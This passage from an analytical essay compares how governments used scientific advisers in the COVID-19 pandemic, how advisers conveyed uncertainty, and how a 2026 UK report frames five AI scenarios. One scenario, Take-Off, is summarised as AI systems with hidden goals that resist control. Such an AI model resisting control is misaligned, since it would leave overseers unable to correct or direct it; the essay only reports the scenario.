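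The project is a counter-advisory body, like Independent SAGE, but it had a stronger reason to exist because ACIP has stopped meeting, whereas SAGE was meeting regularly when Independent SAGE appeared. The paediatricians had published vaccine advice for decades before this dispute, so parents and doctors already knew them.

Unlike the federal committee, none of these groups can add a vaccine to the federal programme for children. The main insurers' association has promised to cover the vaccines recommended before the changes, but only until the end of 2026. Jason Goldman, a former president of the American College of Physicians, said the societies lack the resources to replace the committee. IDSA Reporter's *ACIP disruption leaves vaccine policy questions unresolved* (2026) quotes him calling their work "a Band-Aid, but a necessary one". The state alliances consist mainly of states with Democratic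 governors, so the advice families receive may come to depend on which party runs their state.

### Trust by party

Trust in the CDC had already divided along party lines in 2020. In April, polls by the health research organisation KFF found that large majorities in both parties trusted the agency for reliable information about the coronavirus, including about nine in ten Republicans. By September, only about six in ten Republicans did, compared with roughly three-quarters of Democrats. Trump's attacks on the agencies probably contributed to the decline, as did the CDC's own mistakes, such as sending out faulty test kits in February and changing its advice on masks.

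Kennedy said in June 2025 that a "clean sweep" of the CDC's vaccine advisory committee was needed to restore public confidence in vaccine science. In KFF's polls, trust in the CDC fell after he took office, mainly among Democrats, and their losses have so far been larger than any gains among Republicans. By early 2026, a little over half of Democrats and about four in ten Republicans trusted the CDC for information about vaccines. KFF's 2020 poll asked about the coronavirus instead, so its figures are not strictly comparable.

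## National advisory systems compared, and how they fared in the pandemic

Robert F. Kennedy Jr. could dismiss a whole vaccine committee because the US health secretary appoints its members. Other countries choose and protect their advisers differently, and the pandemic tested all these arrangements at once. *The forest or the trees?* (Evidence & Policy Blog, 2024), a review of research on COVID-19 advisory bodies, finds that in several countries a senior politician, usually a minister, appointed the members directly, and that selection was rarely fully transparent. Countries with a strong tradition of policy advice relied more on existing bodies.

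| System | Main advisers on the pandemic | Who appointed or oversaw them | Was the advice public? | Did they also run policy? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UK | GCSA and England's chief medical officer, through SAGE | The government; the GCSA reports to the cabinet secretary, the top civil servant | Mostly, from May 2020 | No |
| New Zealand | Director-general of health | The public service commissioner | Often only later | Yes, as head of the health ministry |
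| Ireland | National Public Health Emergency Team | The health department | Yes, usually after ministers had decided | Partly; a senior health official chaired it |
| Sweden | Public Health Agency | The government appoints its director-general | Recommendations yes, internal reasoning less so | Yes |
| Germany | Robert Koch Institute and the Leopoldina academy | The health ministry oversees the institute; the academy elects its own members | Yes | No |
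| France | Scientific council | The government | Yes, sometimes late | No |
| Japan | Expert Meeting | The government | Analyses yes, full minutes no | No |
| EU | Panel of seven epidemiologists and virologists | The president of the European Commission | In summary | No |

New Zealand and Ireland have both had a chief scientific adviser, but health officials gave most of the important advice during the pandemic. A country's permanent advisory posts are therefore a poor guide to whom its leaders will consult in an emergency.

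### The agency that led Sweden's response

Sweden's Public Health Agency both assessed the evidence and designed most of the measures. In spring 2020 it relied mainly on voluntary guidance. Shops and restaurants stayed open, and the limit on public gatherings did not fall to 50 people until 29 March.

The official inquiry, the Swedish COVID-19 Commission (2022), thought that the voluntary approach and the decision to keep schools open for younger children were fundamentally right. But it found the measures too few and too late. It said that places such as restaurants and shopping centres should have been closed for a time in mid-March. It also criticised ministers for depending too much on one agency, whose director-general alone was ultimately responsible for every assessment. The agency appointed a group of outside scientists to advise it only on 17 April, after it had settled its approach.

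The health minister, Lena Hallengren, rejected this. She told The Local that the agency was "hundreds of experts", and that it would have been strange for her to rely on particular individuals instead. Her answer does not address the main problem, which is that ministers received one conclusion that already combined evidence and value judgements, and could not see where the experts disagreed. The agency had to weigh disease control against other effects on public health before it made a recommendation.

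In March 2020 the same government spent heavily on the economy before it knew how bad the recession would be, and in the end it used only half of the money it had set aside that year. The agency, however, wanted good evidence before it acted on the disease. The Swedish COVID-19 Commission thought the agency should have been as willing as the finance ministry to act early and correct its mistakes later. The commission concluded that the agency should no longer be the government's only source of advice in a pandemic.

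### Leaders who bypassed or overruled their advisers

Japan, France and Ireland kept advice and decisions further apart, and their leaders sometimes acted without consulting their advisers or against their advice. Japan's government set up an advisory body, the Expert Meeting, in February 2020. Prime Minister Shinzo Abe did not consult it before asking every school in the country, on 27 February, to close from the following week. The experts later became so prominent that many people thought they were making policy. On 24 June they held a press conference to propose a clearer division of roles, and while they were speaking a minister announced elsewhere that the government would replace the Expert Meeting. Its deputy chair, Shigeru Omi, learned of this from a reporter's question. The new committee, unlike the old one, included economists.

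In France, President Emmanuel Macron announced on 13 April 2020 that schools would start to reopen on 11 May, because many poorer children could not learn online. A week later his scientific council advised keeping them closed until September, but it acknowledged that he had made a political decision and advised on how to reopen safely. The government published the advice on 25 April. This is close to how Pielke thinks advisers and politicians should work together, since the public could see what the advisers recommended and that the president had put children's education first. Infections stayed low until the summer, which the council could not have known when it gave its advice.

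The French council had ten medical scientists, two social scientists and the head of an anti-poverty charity. *Comparative Covid Response* (Jasanoff, Hilgartner and colleagues, 2021) records complaints that the council was too close to the president and had too many epidemiologists. The schools decision is some evidence against the first complaint. But Macron took his main decisions in the National Defence Council, whose proceedings are secret, so outsiders cannot tell how he used the advice.

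Ireland's emergency team, led by the chief medical officer, Tony Holohan, recommended the strictest level of restrictions on 4 October 2020. The advice leaked before ministers had discussed it. They rejected it the next day, and the deputy prime minister, Leo Varadkar, said on television that the team had not thought it through. The government then imposed the same level of restrictions from 22 October, about two and a half weeks after rejecting it. In England, more than six weeks passed between SAGE's list of measures on 21 September and the November lockdown. The public quarrel in Ireland was unpleasant, but it let voters see immediately what the advisers and ministers had each wanted.

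New Zealand's case is harder to judge because the written and spoken advice may have differed. The country kept the virus out for most of 2020 and 2021. *Whītiki Aotearoa* (2026), the report of its Royal Commission of Inquiry into COVID-19 Lessons Learned, concluded that the country had done well overall but had been slow to adapt to later variants. It also found that the government had kept Auckland in lockdown in 2021 for longer than officials advised. Chris Hipkins, the minister responsible at the time, replied that the director-general of health, Ashley Bloomfield, had argued for the longer lockdown at the cabinet meeting, regardless of what his written advice said (Lynch, 2026, *Hipkins says ministers were not given key vaccine risk advice*).

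If Hipkins is right, a reader of the published paper would wrongly conclude that ministers had ignored their adviser. Ministers' decision to keep the boundary around Auckland closed for two weeks after a new system of restrictions began is easier to assess. Bloomfield told a parliamentary committee that it was not justified on public health grounds, according to RNZ's *Auckland boundary two-week delay not material in terms of the risk*.

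In July 2026 New Zealand's government promised that in a future pandemic it would publish the key advice behind decisions affecting people's rights within five working days. Lynch (2026), in *Government response to Covid19 investigation*, reports that the health ministry will also ask ministers to confirm when they receive clinical advice. This request follows a dispute over whether ministers had seen their vaccine advisers' concerns about requiring two doses for teenagers. The five-day rule is much firmer than the UK's promise to publish "as and when appropriate", although officials can still withhold material under New Zealand's freedom of information law. The rule would have settled the argument about Auckland only if someone had also recorded what Bloomfield said.

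### Germany's academy and the EU's panel

Germany relied on established institutions. The Robert Koch Institute, the national public health agency, tracked the epidemic, while the Leopoldina, the national academy of sciences, published its views on policy. On 8 December 2020 the academy called for a hard lockdown over Christmas. The next day Chancellor Angela Merkel urged parliament to follow its advice. On 13 December she and the leaders of Germany's states agreed to close schools and most shops from 16 December.

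Merkel had wanted stricter measures for weeks, so the academy probably did not change her mind. It may have helped her persuade the state leaders, who had been more reluctant, but deaths were rising fast enough to persuade them without it. Michael Esfeld, a philosopher of science and member of the academy, asked it to withdraw the statement because he thought it presented a contested political choice as a scientific necessity. The academy had given what Birch calls normatively heavy advice, and because the advice was public, Merkel could use it against her opponents.

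After the post of chief scientific adviser lapsed in 2014, the European Commission appointed its group of seven advisers, partly because environmental organisations had complained that the post gave one person too much influence. In March 2020, the Commission's president, Ursula von der Leyen, created a separate panel of seven epidemiologists and virologists for the pandemic rather than rely on that group. With the panel's help, the Commission published a plan on 15 April to coordinate the lifting of restrictions across Europe. Austria had reopened small shops the day before, and Denmark reopened its schools to younger children the same day. The panel's expertise made little difference because national governments, not the Commission, had the power to impose and lift lockdowns.

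### Posts created and changed since 2024

New Zealand has changed its chief adviser's position most. The post was vacant from June 2024 until May 2025, when the prime minister appointed John Roche, the chief science adviser at the Ministry for Primary Industries. RNZ's *John Roche named as PM's new chief science advisor* (2025) reports that he also became deputy chair of a new advisory council under the science minister. His two predecessors came on loan from universities, while Roche remains a public servant. In *PM's new chief science advisor on role changes* (2025), he told 1News that his advice was as frank and independent as theirs, but also "considerate of the drivers of the day".

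A public servant may better understand what ministers need, but a professor on loan can disagree with the prime minister and still have a job to return to. Roche's work has also moved towards policy for science. In 2025 he was concentrating on the government's reform of research funding and institutes, whereas his predecessors produced reports on subjects such as cannabis and gang violence.

Ireland has separated the job of science adviser from that of running its main science funding agency. Mark Ferguson held both jobs from 2012 to 2022, so he advised the government that funded his agency. After a gap of about two years, the government appointed the geneticist Aoife McLysaght as its science adviser in 2024. In April 2025 Japan merged its infectious disease institute with a large medical centre to form the Japan Institute for Health Security. This gives the government a permanent source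 of advice on epidemics, so it should have less need to assemble experts after the next outbreak begins.

### Three comparative studies

Researchers began comparing these systems during the pandemic. Sheila Jasanoff and Stephen Hilgartner led a project in which more than 60 researchers wrote case studies of 16 countries on five continents. They looked at health, the economy and politics together, and sorted the countries into three groups. "Control" countries such as Taiwan contained the virus early, "consensus" countries such as Germany agreed on what to do, and "chaos" countries such as the United States and the UK fought over almost everything.

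Jasanoff and colleagues concluded that people trusted official experts where they already trusted their government. Jasanoff and Hilgartner therefore argue in *A Stress Test for Politics* (Verfassungsblog, 2021) that distrust of experts is a symptom of political division more than a cause of bad policy. Expertise alone did not bring success. The United States had one of the worst records in the pandemic, although an index of readiness for epidemics had ranked it first in the world.

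That is plausible, but the three groups do not test it well. The researchers used conflict over experts and policy to identify the chaos countries, so finding more conflict there is not surprising. The classification is also better at describing that conflict than at predicting deaths, since the consensus group includes both Japan, which had few deaths in 2020, and Sweden, which had many.

Pielke's project, EScAPE (Evaluation of Science Advice in a Pandemic Emergency), looked more closely at the advisers. More than 100 researchers wrote case studies of advisory systems in almost 20 countries. Pielke reports that countries did not agree on what science advice was for. Italy consulted experts in public health, social science and ethics but never combined their work into coherent advice. Japan entered the pandemic with more advisory capacity because of what it had learned from Fukushima.

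EScAPE also found unofficial groups like Independent SAGE in several countries. In the Philippines, the group OCTA Research became a leading source of advice. One of its members told Nature (2024) that it succeeded because it included economists and a media specialist as well as doctors, and took care not to embarrass politicians in public. Pielke's main conclusion was that "no one really got it right". He may be correct, but separate teams wrote the case studies without a common scale, so the project cannot show which system came closest.

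Nature also surveyed specialists in science advice around the world. Nearly 60 per cent of respondents thought that science had successfully informed their own country's pandemic policy, a more favourable assessment than Pielke's. But only about 400 of the 6,000 people who received the survey answered it, and many of them work in the systems they were judging.

In a third, narrower study, *Role of scientific advice in covid-19 policy* (BMJ, 2022), Jarman, Rozenblum and colleagues compared the UK's four governments with France and Germany. They used published research and government websites to find out who advised each government, whether the advice was public, and whether advisers could go beyond the questions they were asked. They rated Germany the most transparent and France the least, with Scotland and Wales somewhat ahead of the UK government. SAGE became more transparent during 2020,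 but in their view it never became autonomous, because the government chose its members, provided its staff and decided when it met.

SAGE's modellers often started work unasked, but SAGE itself did not meet for long periods in 2021. The study's praise for Germany's "more autonomous" institutions now looks less justified. Minutes of the Robert Koch Institute's crisis team, which became public in 2024, record that in February 2022 the health ministry refused to let the institute lower its risk assessment. Researchers who relied on official websites could not see what the ministry had stopped the institute from publishing.

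### Why death rates cannot rank advisory systems

*Experts and evidence in Covid-19* (2022) sorted countries by how much they involved experts and considered this alongside their cases, deaths and vaccinations. Comparing deaths can't settle these arguments, because advice affects deaths only if leaders act on it and people comply. Deaths also depend on many other things, including a population's age and health, its housing, and how early the virus arrived.

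The date of arrival alone can hide any effect of good advice. Suppose two governments get the same advice and lock down on the same day, but the virus reached one country ten days earlier. If infections double every three and a quarter days, as Birch's figures imply they did in England in March 2020, the first country will have about eight times as many:

2^(10 / 3.25) ≈ 8.4

The ranking also depends on the period measured. At times in spring 2020 Sweden had one of the highest death rates in Europe, but its excess mortality (deaths above the normal number) over 2020 and 2021 was among the lowest. Sweden had the same public health agency and director-general for most of that time. The number of deaths also depends on how a COVID-19 death is defined. By early 2022 one Swedish authority had counted about 15,000 people whose doctors gave COVID-19 as the underlying cause of death, while the Public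 Health Agency, which used a faster method, had counted 16,441.

A low death rate also does not prove that advisers were right. New Zealand is a group of remote islands and could close its borders before the virus had spread widely. British ministers followed SAGE's advice closely in early March 2020, and the advice was wrong. A study that measured only how much ministers listened would have given Britain a high score for those weeks. A more useful assessment examines what the advisers could have known at the time, what they recommended, and how soon the government changed course. The Swedish inquiry took this approach, so it could criticise the country's response in spring 2020 while welcoming the low mortality over two years.

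### Four governments with much the same advice

The UK offers a better comparison, because the governments of Scotland, Wales and Northern Ireland set their own health policy and all relied heavily on SAGE. That shared advice may be part of the reason all four nations locked down on 23 March 2020, which the UK's inquiry thought too late in every case. It can explain less of their later differences. On 10 May Johnson replaced "stay at home" with "stay alert" in England, but the other three governments had much the same evidence about the virus, were less willing to take the risk, and kept the old message. In the autumn, Wales and Northern Ireland chose short lockdowns while England refused one.

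The comparison is imperfect because the governments did not have equal funds. Only the UK Treasury could pay for large-scale wage support, so a Welsh or Scottish minister who wanted a longer lockdown had to consider whether London would fund it. They also had unequal access to the advice, as Hallett describes. SAGE invited Wales's chief scientific adviser to its first meetings, but health was not part of his job and he did not go. Nobody from the Welsh government attended until 11 February. The first minister, Mark Drakeford, could not rule out that Wales would have acted differently if its public health agency had been able to speak to ministers directly.

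In Scotland, Nicola Sturgeon wanted advice that fitted Scottish conditions and scientists she could question herself, so she set up her own advisory group. She found it reliable, but the chief medical officer attended only 8 of its 40 meetings in 2020, and the group often struggled to reach senior decision-makers.

Northern Ireland had the most fragile arrangement. It had no chief scientific adviser for the whole government, and the health department's adviser, Ian Young, was ill from 12 February to 23 March 2020. Ministers had no group to interpret SAGE's papers for them until Young set one up on 27 April. The chief medical officer, Michael McBride, advised ministers but also ran public health policy and helped to manage the health department, which he said was almost like trying to "wear two hats". Hallett doubted that he could advise the whole government without reflecting his department's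 interests.

Sweden's agency had also combined advice with policy, and the two inquiries reached similar conclusions, although Sweden has more than five times as many people as Northern Ireland. Giving one person several jobs is hard to avoid in a small administration, but it leaves ministers outside the health department with nobody else to ask. Northern Ireland created a chief scientific and technology adviser for its whole government in June 2024. Hallett also recommended making the chief medical officer an independent adviser with no management role in the health department.

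## Communicating uncertainty: pandemic practice and experiments

Independent advisers who can speak directly to ministers still have to make clear how sure they are. During the pandemic, ministers and journalists often confused three kinds of statement about the future.

A forecast estimates what will happen, such as the number of COVID-19 patients in hospital next Friday. A scenario estimates what would happen under stated conditions, such as a winter with no new restrictions. Hallett describes these as answers to "what will" and "what if" questions. A reasonable worst case, like the one for swine flu, is a scenario with pessimistic assumptions and no countermeasures.

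Forecasts and scenarios have to be judged differently in hindsight. If a forecaster expects 500 deaths and 100 people die, the forecast was wrong. But if a scenario assumed no new restrictions and the government then imposed some, the actual death toll cannot show whether the scenario was wrong. Governments usually also try to prevent the reasonable worst case they prepare for, so planners did not necessarily exaggerate if it never happens.

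SPI-M-O, the modelling group that reported to SAGE, produced long-term scenarios and six-week projections. The projections assumed that policy and behaviour would stay the same. SPI-M-O's *Long term winter scenarios preparatory working analysis* (2020) explains why the projections stopped at six weeks. Infections that have already happened largely determine the numbers for the next three weeks. By the sixth week, the unknown effects of recent measures matter too, and beyond that the numbers are very uncertain.

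### The charts of 31 October 2020

Boris Johnson announced England's second lockdown at a press conference on 31 October 2020. Before he spoke, Patrick Vallance showed four curves of possible daily deaths in England that winter. Four modelling groups had produced them between 9 and 19 October to help prepare a new reasonable worst case. The groups assumed that R would start between 1.3 and 1.5, that winter would raise transmission by about 10 per cent, and that the government would add no measures to those in place in early October. By the press conference, the government had introduced local tiers of restrictions.

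The highest of the four curves, from Public Health England and Cambridge University, peaked at more than 4,000 deaths a day. The other three peaked at roughly half that or less. The UK government's *Slides to accompany coronavirus press conference* (2020) labelled the curves "THESE ARE SCENARIOS - NOT PREDICTIONS OR FORECASTS".

In *Prime Minister's statement on coronavirus (COVID-19)*, Johnson (2020) then told viewers that the models suggested deaths could reach "several thousand a day" unless the government acted. He kept the main condition but did not mention that the curves were preliminary and did not allow for the tiers. A BBC report, *Covid: Regulator criticises data used to justify lockdown*, called the highest curve a "forecast".

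The curve was also too high, which better labelling would not have fixed. According to the BBC, it showed 1,000 deaths a day by the end of October, when the true average was about a quarter of that. The modellers had already produced a lower estimate, but the advisers did not use it.

MPs questioned Vallance and Chris Whitty three days later, in a hearing published as the Science and Technology Committee's *UK Science, Research and Technology Capability and Influence in Global Disease Outbreaks* (2020). Graham Stringer told Vallance that most people would remember only the figure of 4,000 deaths. Vallance replied that he had presented the curves as scenarios and said he regretted it if that had not come across. He accepted that the highest curve was an outlier and that "data trumps models", but denied that it was discredited.

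Vallance had described the curves correctly, but Stringer's criticism was stronger. People naturally take a chart shown just before a lockdown announcement as the reason for the lockdown, and it is a good reason only if something like it is likely to happen. Vallance had also blurred the distinction between scenarios and predictions himself, by defending an earlier scenario of 50,000 cases a day partly on the grounds that the real numbers had turned out very close to it. That defence invited blame if other scenarios did not come true.

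The government could have justified acting without the curves. The six-week projections, which had been fairly accurate over the previous month, showed hospital admissions passing their spring peak in late November. Whitty preferred to rely on what had already happened. England had 536 COVID-19 patients in hospital on 7 September, more than 2,500 at the start of October and more than 10,000 by 3 November.

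The Office for Statistics Regulation's *Why trust and transparency are vital in a pandemic* criticised the government for publishing the sources for its slides three days late, the day before MPs voted on the lockdown. The government had not published the data and assumptions behind the reasonable worst case that Johnson cited. The UK did pass 1,000 deaths a day in January 2021, but only after a lockdown, a reopening and the spread of the Alpha variant. The October curves assumed none of these events, so the January deaths neither confirm nor refute them.

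### Doubling times and delay

Small differences in assumptions produced large differences between the curves because epidemics grow exponentially. If infections double every *T* days, they multiply by 2^(*t*/*T*) in *t* days. The table starts with 1,000 infections and assumes nothing slows the spread.

| Doubling time | After 1 week | After 2 weeks | After 4 weeks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 days | 5,000 | 25,000 | 645,000 |
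| 4 days | 3,400 | 11,300 | 128,000 |
| 5 days | 2,600 | 7,000 | 49,000 |

An adviser who believes infections double every five days when they double every three will underestimate them by about half after a week and by a factor of thirteen after four weeks.

A real example follows the same pattern. *Estimating the effects of lockdown timing on COVID-19 cases and deaths* calculated that England would have had 74 per cent fewer confirmed cases by June 2020 if measures had begun a week earlier, and 93 per cent fewer if they had begun two weeks earlier. One week's head start leaves 26 per cent of the cases, and a second week leaves 26 per cent of those:

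0.26 × 0.26 ≈ 0.07, or 7 per cent

That corresponds to a doubling time of about 3.6 days.

*Key epidemiological drivers and impact of interventions in the 2020 SARS-CoV-2 epidemic* estimated that a further week's delay would have raised deaths in England's first wave from 48,600 to 132,800 (range 91,900 to 180,700). That is 84,200 more deaths, compared with the roughly 23,000 that acting a week earlier would have prevented.

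Some accounts of the 23,000 figure, like the Inquiry's own summary, left out its uncertainty. The BBC's *UK did 'too little, too late', leading to thousands more Covid deaths* reported that the delay had "led to 23,000 more deaths", presenting a modelled estimate as a count. The BMA's *23,000 COVID deaths could have been avoided with earlier lockdown, inquiry finds* did attribute the figure to modelling and call it approximate.

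Ministers also see the results of their decisions late. *Challenges in control of Covid-19* (Pellis, Scarabel and colleagues, 2020) estimates from European data that cases doubled about every three days before governments intervened, and that a measure typically took nine days to show an effect. After the UK told people with symptoms to isolate on 13 March, daily cases rose about eightfold before growth began to slow. A government that waits to see whether a mild measure works may therefore face a much larger epidemic by the time it finds out.

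Pellis and colleagues thought the doubling time was a better guide to urgency than R. Researchers can estimate it directly from case numbers. To calculate R, they also have to assume, for example, how often people infect others before they have symptoms, so the same growth rate was consistent with an R of 2 or 4. R still helps governments judge how much transmission they have to prevent, but not how quickly they have to act.

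The doubling of infections also limits what other improvements can achieve. Pellis and colleagues noted that twice as many hospital beds would have gained only three days. At the November hearing, Jeremy Hunt asked why deaths might return to their spring peak when treatment had improved so much. Whitty answered that even if the death rate had halved, one doubling of infections would cancel the gain.

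### How advisers conveyed confidence to ministers

Some of SAGE's minutes gave a confidence level for particular conclusions, but most did not. Whitty told the Inquiry that SAGE should have had the discipline to state high or low confidence from the beginning. Without a rating, a minister could not easily tell a finding supported by many studies from a best guess. Marking SAGE's early assumption about doubling times as low confidence, for example, might have led someone in Downing Street to ask what would happen if the true figure was three days.

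Ratings would have helped only if ministers understood the quantities being rated. Helen MacNamara, then deputy cabinet secretary, said that many ministers lacked confidence in their ability to understand technical material. Vallance's private evening notes, which Hallett quotes, describe Johnson as "clearly bamboozled" at a meeting about schools on 4 May 2020. In June Vallance wrote that Johnson found relative and absolute risk "almost impossible to understand", and on 22 July that Johnson "just couldn't get" doubling times.

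Vallance wrote these notes at the end of long days, and he later told the Inquiry that Johnson was not necessarily unusual. Even the head of the FDA, a doctor, confused relative and absolute risk that August. Johnson, or at least his speechwriters, also seem to have learned something by 31 October, when he correctly explained that new hospital beds could not keep up because the virus was "doubling faster than we could conceivably add capacity". But if the July note is accurate, Johnson did not understand the central feature of the epidemic four months after the first lockdown.

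Matthew Keeling, a modeller at the University of Warwick, said politicians often asked questions far beyond the scope of any model. Most models could not predict how frightened people would change their behaviour, because researchers had no reliable theory of such changes. Andrew Morris, who chaired Scotland's advisory group, said governments often preferred a single best prediction to an account of the uncertainty.

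Angela McLean, then co-chair of SPI-M-O, tried to narrow the gap by answering officials' questions at Covid-19 Taskforce meetings and arranging for two modellers to work part-time in the Taskforce. Hallett recommends giving ministers and officials a short course on scientific concepts and modelling at the start of an emergency. This is sensible, but a new minister will have little time for a course in the first week of a crisis, so it would be better to teach the basics beforehand.

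### Calibrated wording

Other advisers have rules for expressing uncertainty. British intelligence analysts use a "probability yardstick" that assigns a range of probabilities to each of seven terms. The IPCC, the climate panel, has a similar scale.

| UK intelligence term | Probability | IPCC term | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Remote chance | 0–5% | Exceptionally unlikely | 0–1% |
| Highly unlikely | 10–20% | Very unlikely | 0–10% |
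| Unlikely | 25–35% | Unlikely | 0–33% |
| Realistic possibility | 40–50% | About as likely as not | 33–66% |
| Likely or probable | 55–75% | Likely | 66–100% |
| Highly likely | 80–90% | Very likely | 90–100% |
| Almost certain | 95–100% | Virtually certain | 99–100% |

The two scales do not match, so an event with a 60 per cent chance is "likely" to an intelligence analyst but only "about as likely as not" to the IPCC. A minister who receives advice from both could easily misunderstand one of them.

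Both systems separate likelihood, the chance that something will happen, from confidence, which depends on the quality of the evidence for the estimate of that chance. A person can be highly confident that a fair coin has a 50 per cent chance of landing heads. They might also give 50 per cent for a coin from a joke shop, but with low confidence, because a few tosses could change the estimate. SAGE's occasional ratings expressed confidence. The Southwood report on BSE did not put a number on the risk it called "most unlikely" or rate the evidence behind that judgement.

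Analysts introduced such scales because experts can agree on a phrase but mean different things by it. In 1951 an American intelligence report called a Soviet-bloc attack on Yugoslavia a "serious possibility". Sherman Kent, who had helped produce the report, later asked his colleagues what odds they had in mind. Their answers ranged from 20 to 80 per cent, although they had all approved the sentence.

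Publishing a scale that defines probability terms is not enough to stop readers from misinterpreting them. Budescu, Por and colleagues (2014), in *The interpretation of IPCC probabilistic statements around the world*, tested people in 24 countries and 17 languages. Readers generally took the IPCC's terms to mean probabilities closer to 50 per cent than the scientists intended, so they underestimated how likely a "very likely" event was. Their interpretations were more accurate when the numbers appeared beside the words.

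Wintle, Fraser and colleagues (2019), in *Verbal probabilities*, found that people interpreted probability terms more accurately when the numbers appeared in the sentence itself. They gave 924 people statements that used the American intelligence agencies' scale of probability terms. Without any guide, people's interpretations matched the official ranges 32 per cent of the time. The rate rose to 66 per cent when the range followed the term in brackets, as in "very unlikely (5–20%)". A link to a table of definitions made little difference. SAGE could therefore have improved its minutes with little effort by putting numbers in the sentences, though about a third of interpretations would probably still have been wrong.

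### Experiments on uncertainty and trust

Officials sometimes fear that admitting uncertainty will make people trust them less. *The effects of communicating uncertainty on public trust in facts and numbers* (van der Bles, van der Linden et al., 2020) reports five experiments, including one on the BBC News website, that tested this with 5,780 people. Participants read about subjects such as immigration and global warming. Some saw only a single figure, while others also saw a numerical range or a verbal caveat that the true figure could be higher or lower. People noticed the uncertainty, but their trust in the figure and its source fell only slightly, and mostly in response to verbal caveats.

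In *Model uncertainty, political contestation, and public trust in science*, Kreps and Kriner (2020) report five survey experiments on COVID-19 with more than 6,000 Americans. Emphasising the uncertainty of projections reduced trust in some contexts. Downplaying that uncertainty could raise support for science-based policies, but only in the short term. If the projections were later reversed, the gain could shrink and trust could fall.

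Batteux, Bilovich and colleagues (2022) measured the effect of such a reversal in a British trial, *Negative consequences of failing to communicate uncertainties during a pandemic*. They gave 328 adults a government announcement about COVID-19 vaccines that sounded either certain or uncertain, then showed everyone conflicting information about how well the vaccines worked. Trust in the government and willingness to be vaccinated each fell about a third of a standard deviation further (*d* = 0.34) among people who had read the certain version.

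Candour can still have an immediate downside. *Transparent communication about negative features of COVID-19 vaccines decreases acceptance but increases trust* (Petersen, Bor and colleagues, 2021) reports experiments with more than 13,000 Americans and Danes. Openly describing a vaccine's drawbacks made people less willing to take it but increased their trust in the health authorities. Vague reassurance did not increase willingness to be vaccinated, and it lowered trust and encouraged belief in conspiracy theories. Phillips had reached a similar conclusion about reassurance over BSE.

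These results conflict partly because the studies tested different kinds of uncertainty. A range around an unemployment figure shows that statisticians know the limits of their measurement, whereas doubt about a projection of deaths may suggest that nobody knows what will happen. *A review of the effects of uncertainty in public science communication* (Gustafson and Rice, 2020) supports this explanation. It found that numerical ranges and probabilities usually had a positive effect or none, while reports that experts disagreed often had a negative effect. This gives SAGE some reason to present a consensus with a range rather than a list of rival opinions, at least in public.

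More recent work has also examined the adviser's manner. *The effect of seeing scientists as intellectually humble on trust in scientists and their research* (Koetke, Schumann and colleagues, 2025) reports five studies with 2,034 people. Participants trusted a scientist more, and were more inclined to believe the research, when the scientist was described as willing to admit mistakes and limits. However, it is easier to trust a scientist described as humble in a study than one who has just changed the official advice on masks.

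All these experiments are much better evidence about the public than about ministers. Most participants read a short text once, answered questions immediately and had nothing at stake. A minister hears from the same advisers for months, can question them, and may have a political reason to prefer one end of a range. A survey cannot reproduce exhaustion or the pressure to announce something by the evening. These experiments therefore cannot show whether routine confidence ratings would have made Johnson act sooner in March 2020.

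Friedman, Lerner and Zeckhauser (2017) came closer by studying national security professionals. In *Behavioral Consequences of Probabilistic Precision*, they gave participants hypothetical decisions and expressed the chances of success in either words or numbers. Those who received numbers were less willing to approve risky actions and more interested in gathering information. This counts against the fear that numbers make decision-makers overconfident. But wanting more information could be dangerous in an epidemic that doubles every three days, so an adviser who gives a probability should also explain the harm that waiting could cause.

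### The five AI scenarios of 2026

*AI Scenarios 2030*, published by the British Government Office for Science in June 2026, describes five ways AI could develop by the end of the decade, a subject on which experts disagree even about what is possible. The office produced the scenarios with the AI Security Institute and the science ministry so that departments could test their policies against the same set of futures.

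| Scenario | AI's abilities by 2030 | Main consequences |
|---|---|---|
| Slow Burn | Better than people at a minority of mental tasks | Little economic growth or job loss, and most harms contained |
| Open Frontier | Better than people at a minority of mental tasks | Freely downloadable models nearly match the best, and misuse spreads |
| Augmented Growth | As good as most people at most mental tasks | An economic boom, with people still supervising most work |
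| Transformation Economy | As good as most people at most mental tasks | Widespread job losses, with most profits going abroad |
| Take-Off | Better than experts at virtually all mental tasks | Rapid growth, but AI systems with hidden goals resist control |

The method dates from 2023, when the office consulted more than 70 experts. They identified five uncertainties that would strongly affect AI's future and gave each two extreme outcomes, which made 32 possible combinations. The office then compared the outcomes with one another and removed combinations that seemed incoherent or implausible. That left 13, and the experts voted for the five they considered most varied and informative.

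For the 2026 edition, the office rewrote the evidence and the stories. It also made job losses a sixth uncertainty, separate from how widely people use AI, and added the Augmented Growth scenario to better balance risks and opportunities. Each scenario has a score from 1 to 5 on every uncertainty. The scores are relative, so a 1 for capability still means systems substantially more capable than those of mid-2026.

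The office ruled likelihood out of scope and gave the scenarios no probabilities. It writes that they are "not predictions", that the real future will mix elements of several, and that one could turn into another. SPI-M-O (2020) had similarly written on 28 October 2020 that hybrids of its own COVID-19 scenarios were plausible, and it did not advocate any of the scenarios. Three days later, people read a different set of scenarios as forecasts despite the label on Vallance's slide.

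The experts voted for a varied set of five AI scenarios, so the number of scenarios of each kind does not indicate how likely that kind is. Some readers may nevertheless assume that each scenario has a 20 per cent chance. Others may notice that AI progress slows in two scenarios, continues in two and accelerates in one, and take the two in which it continues as the official forecast.

The document's key findings also include forecasts that AI will "likely" operate more autonomously by 2030 and that a few companies will keep dominating the most advanced AI. In the Open Frontier scenario, many companies and countries compete at that level, so the second forecast implies that this scenario is less likely than some of the others. The office has therefore given a partial opinion on likelihood, without a scale to show readers how strong that opinion is.

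Readers may also overlook that the scenarios assume the UK government does nothing. This assumption lets departments test new policies, and is similar to the assumption of no further restrictions in the October 2020 curves. If ministers act and the harms in Take-Off never appear, critics may accuse the office of scaremongering, as they accused SPI-M-O's modellers.

The office argues that calculating probabilities cannot remove uncertainty this deep. Leaving probabilities out is reasonable when a department only wants to know whether a policy would work in all five scenarios. But a minister deciding how much to spend on preparing for the Take-Off scenario needs some idea of how likely it is, just as a minister deciding whether to close schools needs to know how likely closure is to work. Without an estimate from advisers, the minister will have to guess or may plan for the scenario that suits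 existing policy. The office could instead ask experts for separate estimates and publish the whole range, with numbers beside the verbal terms for likelihood and a rating of the evidence.

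## Threats and attacks against government scientific advisers

During the pandemic, some government advisers faced threats and violence as well as accusations of scaremongering. In June 2021 two men harassed and assaulted Chris Whitty in St James's Park in London, and he needed close police protection for nine months. Someone threatened to cut the throats of Jonathan Van-Tam's family, and the police asked them in the middle of the night to move out for a few days.

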